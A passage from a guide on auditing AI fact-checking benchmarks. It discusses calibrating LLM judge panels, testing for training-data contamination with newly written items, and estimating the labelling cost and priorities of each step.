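An evaluator with several judges and a labelled set may not need to discard the weak judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels with panels of only the most accurate judges on four benchmarks. After calibration on labelled items, the full panel usually gave better probabilities, even when judges from the same family were removed. A weak judge can help because its disagreements with the other judges mark uncertain items. On RewardBench 2, however, the full panel gave the recorded answers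 a typical probability of about 99.4%. Land and Bikel flagged a tenth of the items they analysed in that benchmark, so the panel may have learned to reproduce some wrong labels.

To test for contamination, the evaluator also needs items created after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. For the bridge checker, these could be recent press releases with newly written claims, labelled under the same criterion. A lower score on the new items might only mean that they are harder, so an older model whose training ended before either set appeared can serve as a control. If the checker scores 6 points lower on the new items than on the old ones and the control scores 2 points lower, contamination could explain the 4-point difference, but with only 200 new items, chance could also explain it.

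Even when tasks are new, models may have been trained on some of the material in them. Lau and colleagues, for example, built their tasks from public company filings and market data. They also keep a set of similar tasks private to check whether later models have overfit to the public ones.

### What each step costs and where to start

The estimates below are for a benchmark of 1,000 short claims. They use Seo and colleagues' figure of about four minutes per claim and two annotators, and leave out time for settling disagreements.

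| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Trace labels and write the criterion | One or two days |
| Blind audit | 13 hours for 100 items, 40 hours for 300 |
| Simulations and worst-case count | Half a day, using saved verdicts |
| Rate correction | Little extra if the audit sample is suitable, otherwise a new labelled sample per model |
| Other backbone models | Model fees and about a day of work |
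| 200 new items | 27 hours of labelling, plus the time to write them |

Specialist material takes far more work. Risse and colleagues spent over 150 hours on 300 functions, and Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours to label feedback from five models. Fees for LLM judges also vary. In BankerToolBench, marking one task cost $0.50 with Gemini 3 Flash and $2.72 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was only 1.3 points more accurate.

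An evaluator with about a week should trace the labels, write the criterion, audit 100 random items blind and calculate how many errors would overturn the result. The same 100 items give a rough first estimate of the checker's sensitivity and specificity. If 20 of them are unsupported and the checker catches 14, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

The next step should depend on the intended claim. If the claim is that one checker beats another, the remaining hours are best spent relabelling the items on which the two disagree. If the claim is that a method works with LLMs in general, testing a second and third backbone model should come before a larger audit. New items are most urgent when the benchmark has been public for years and the score is close to perfect.
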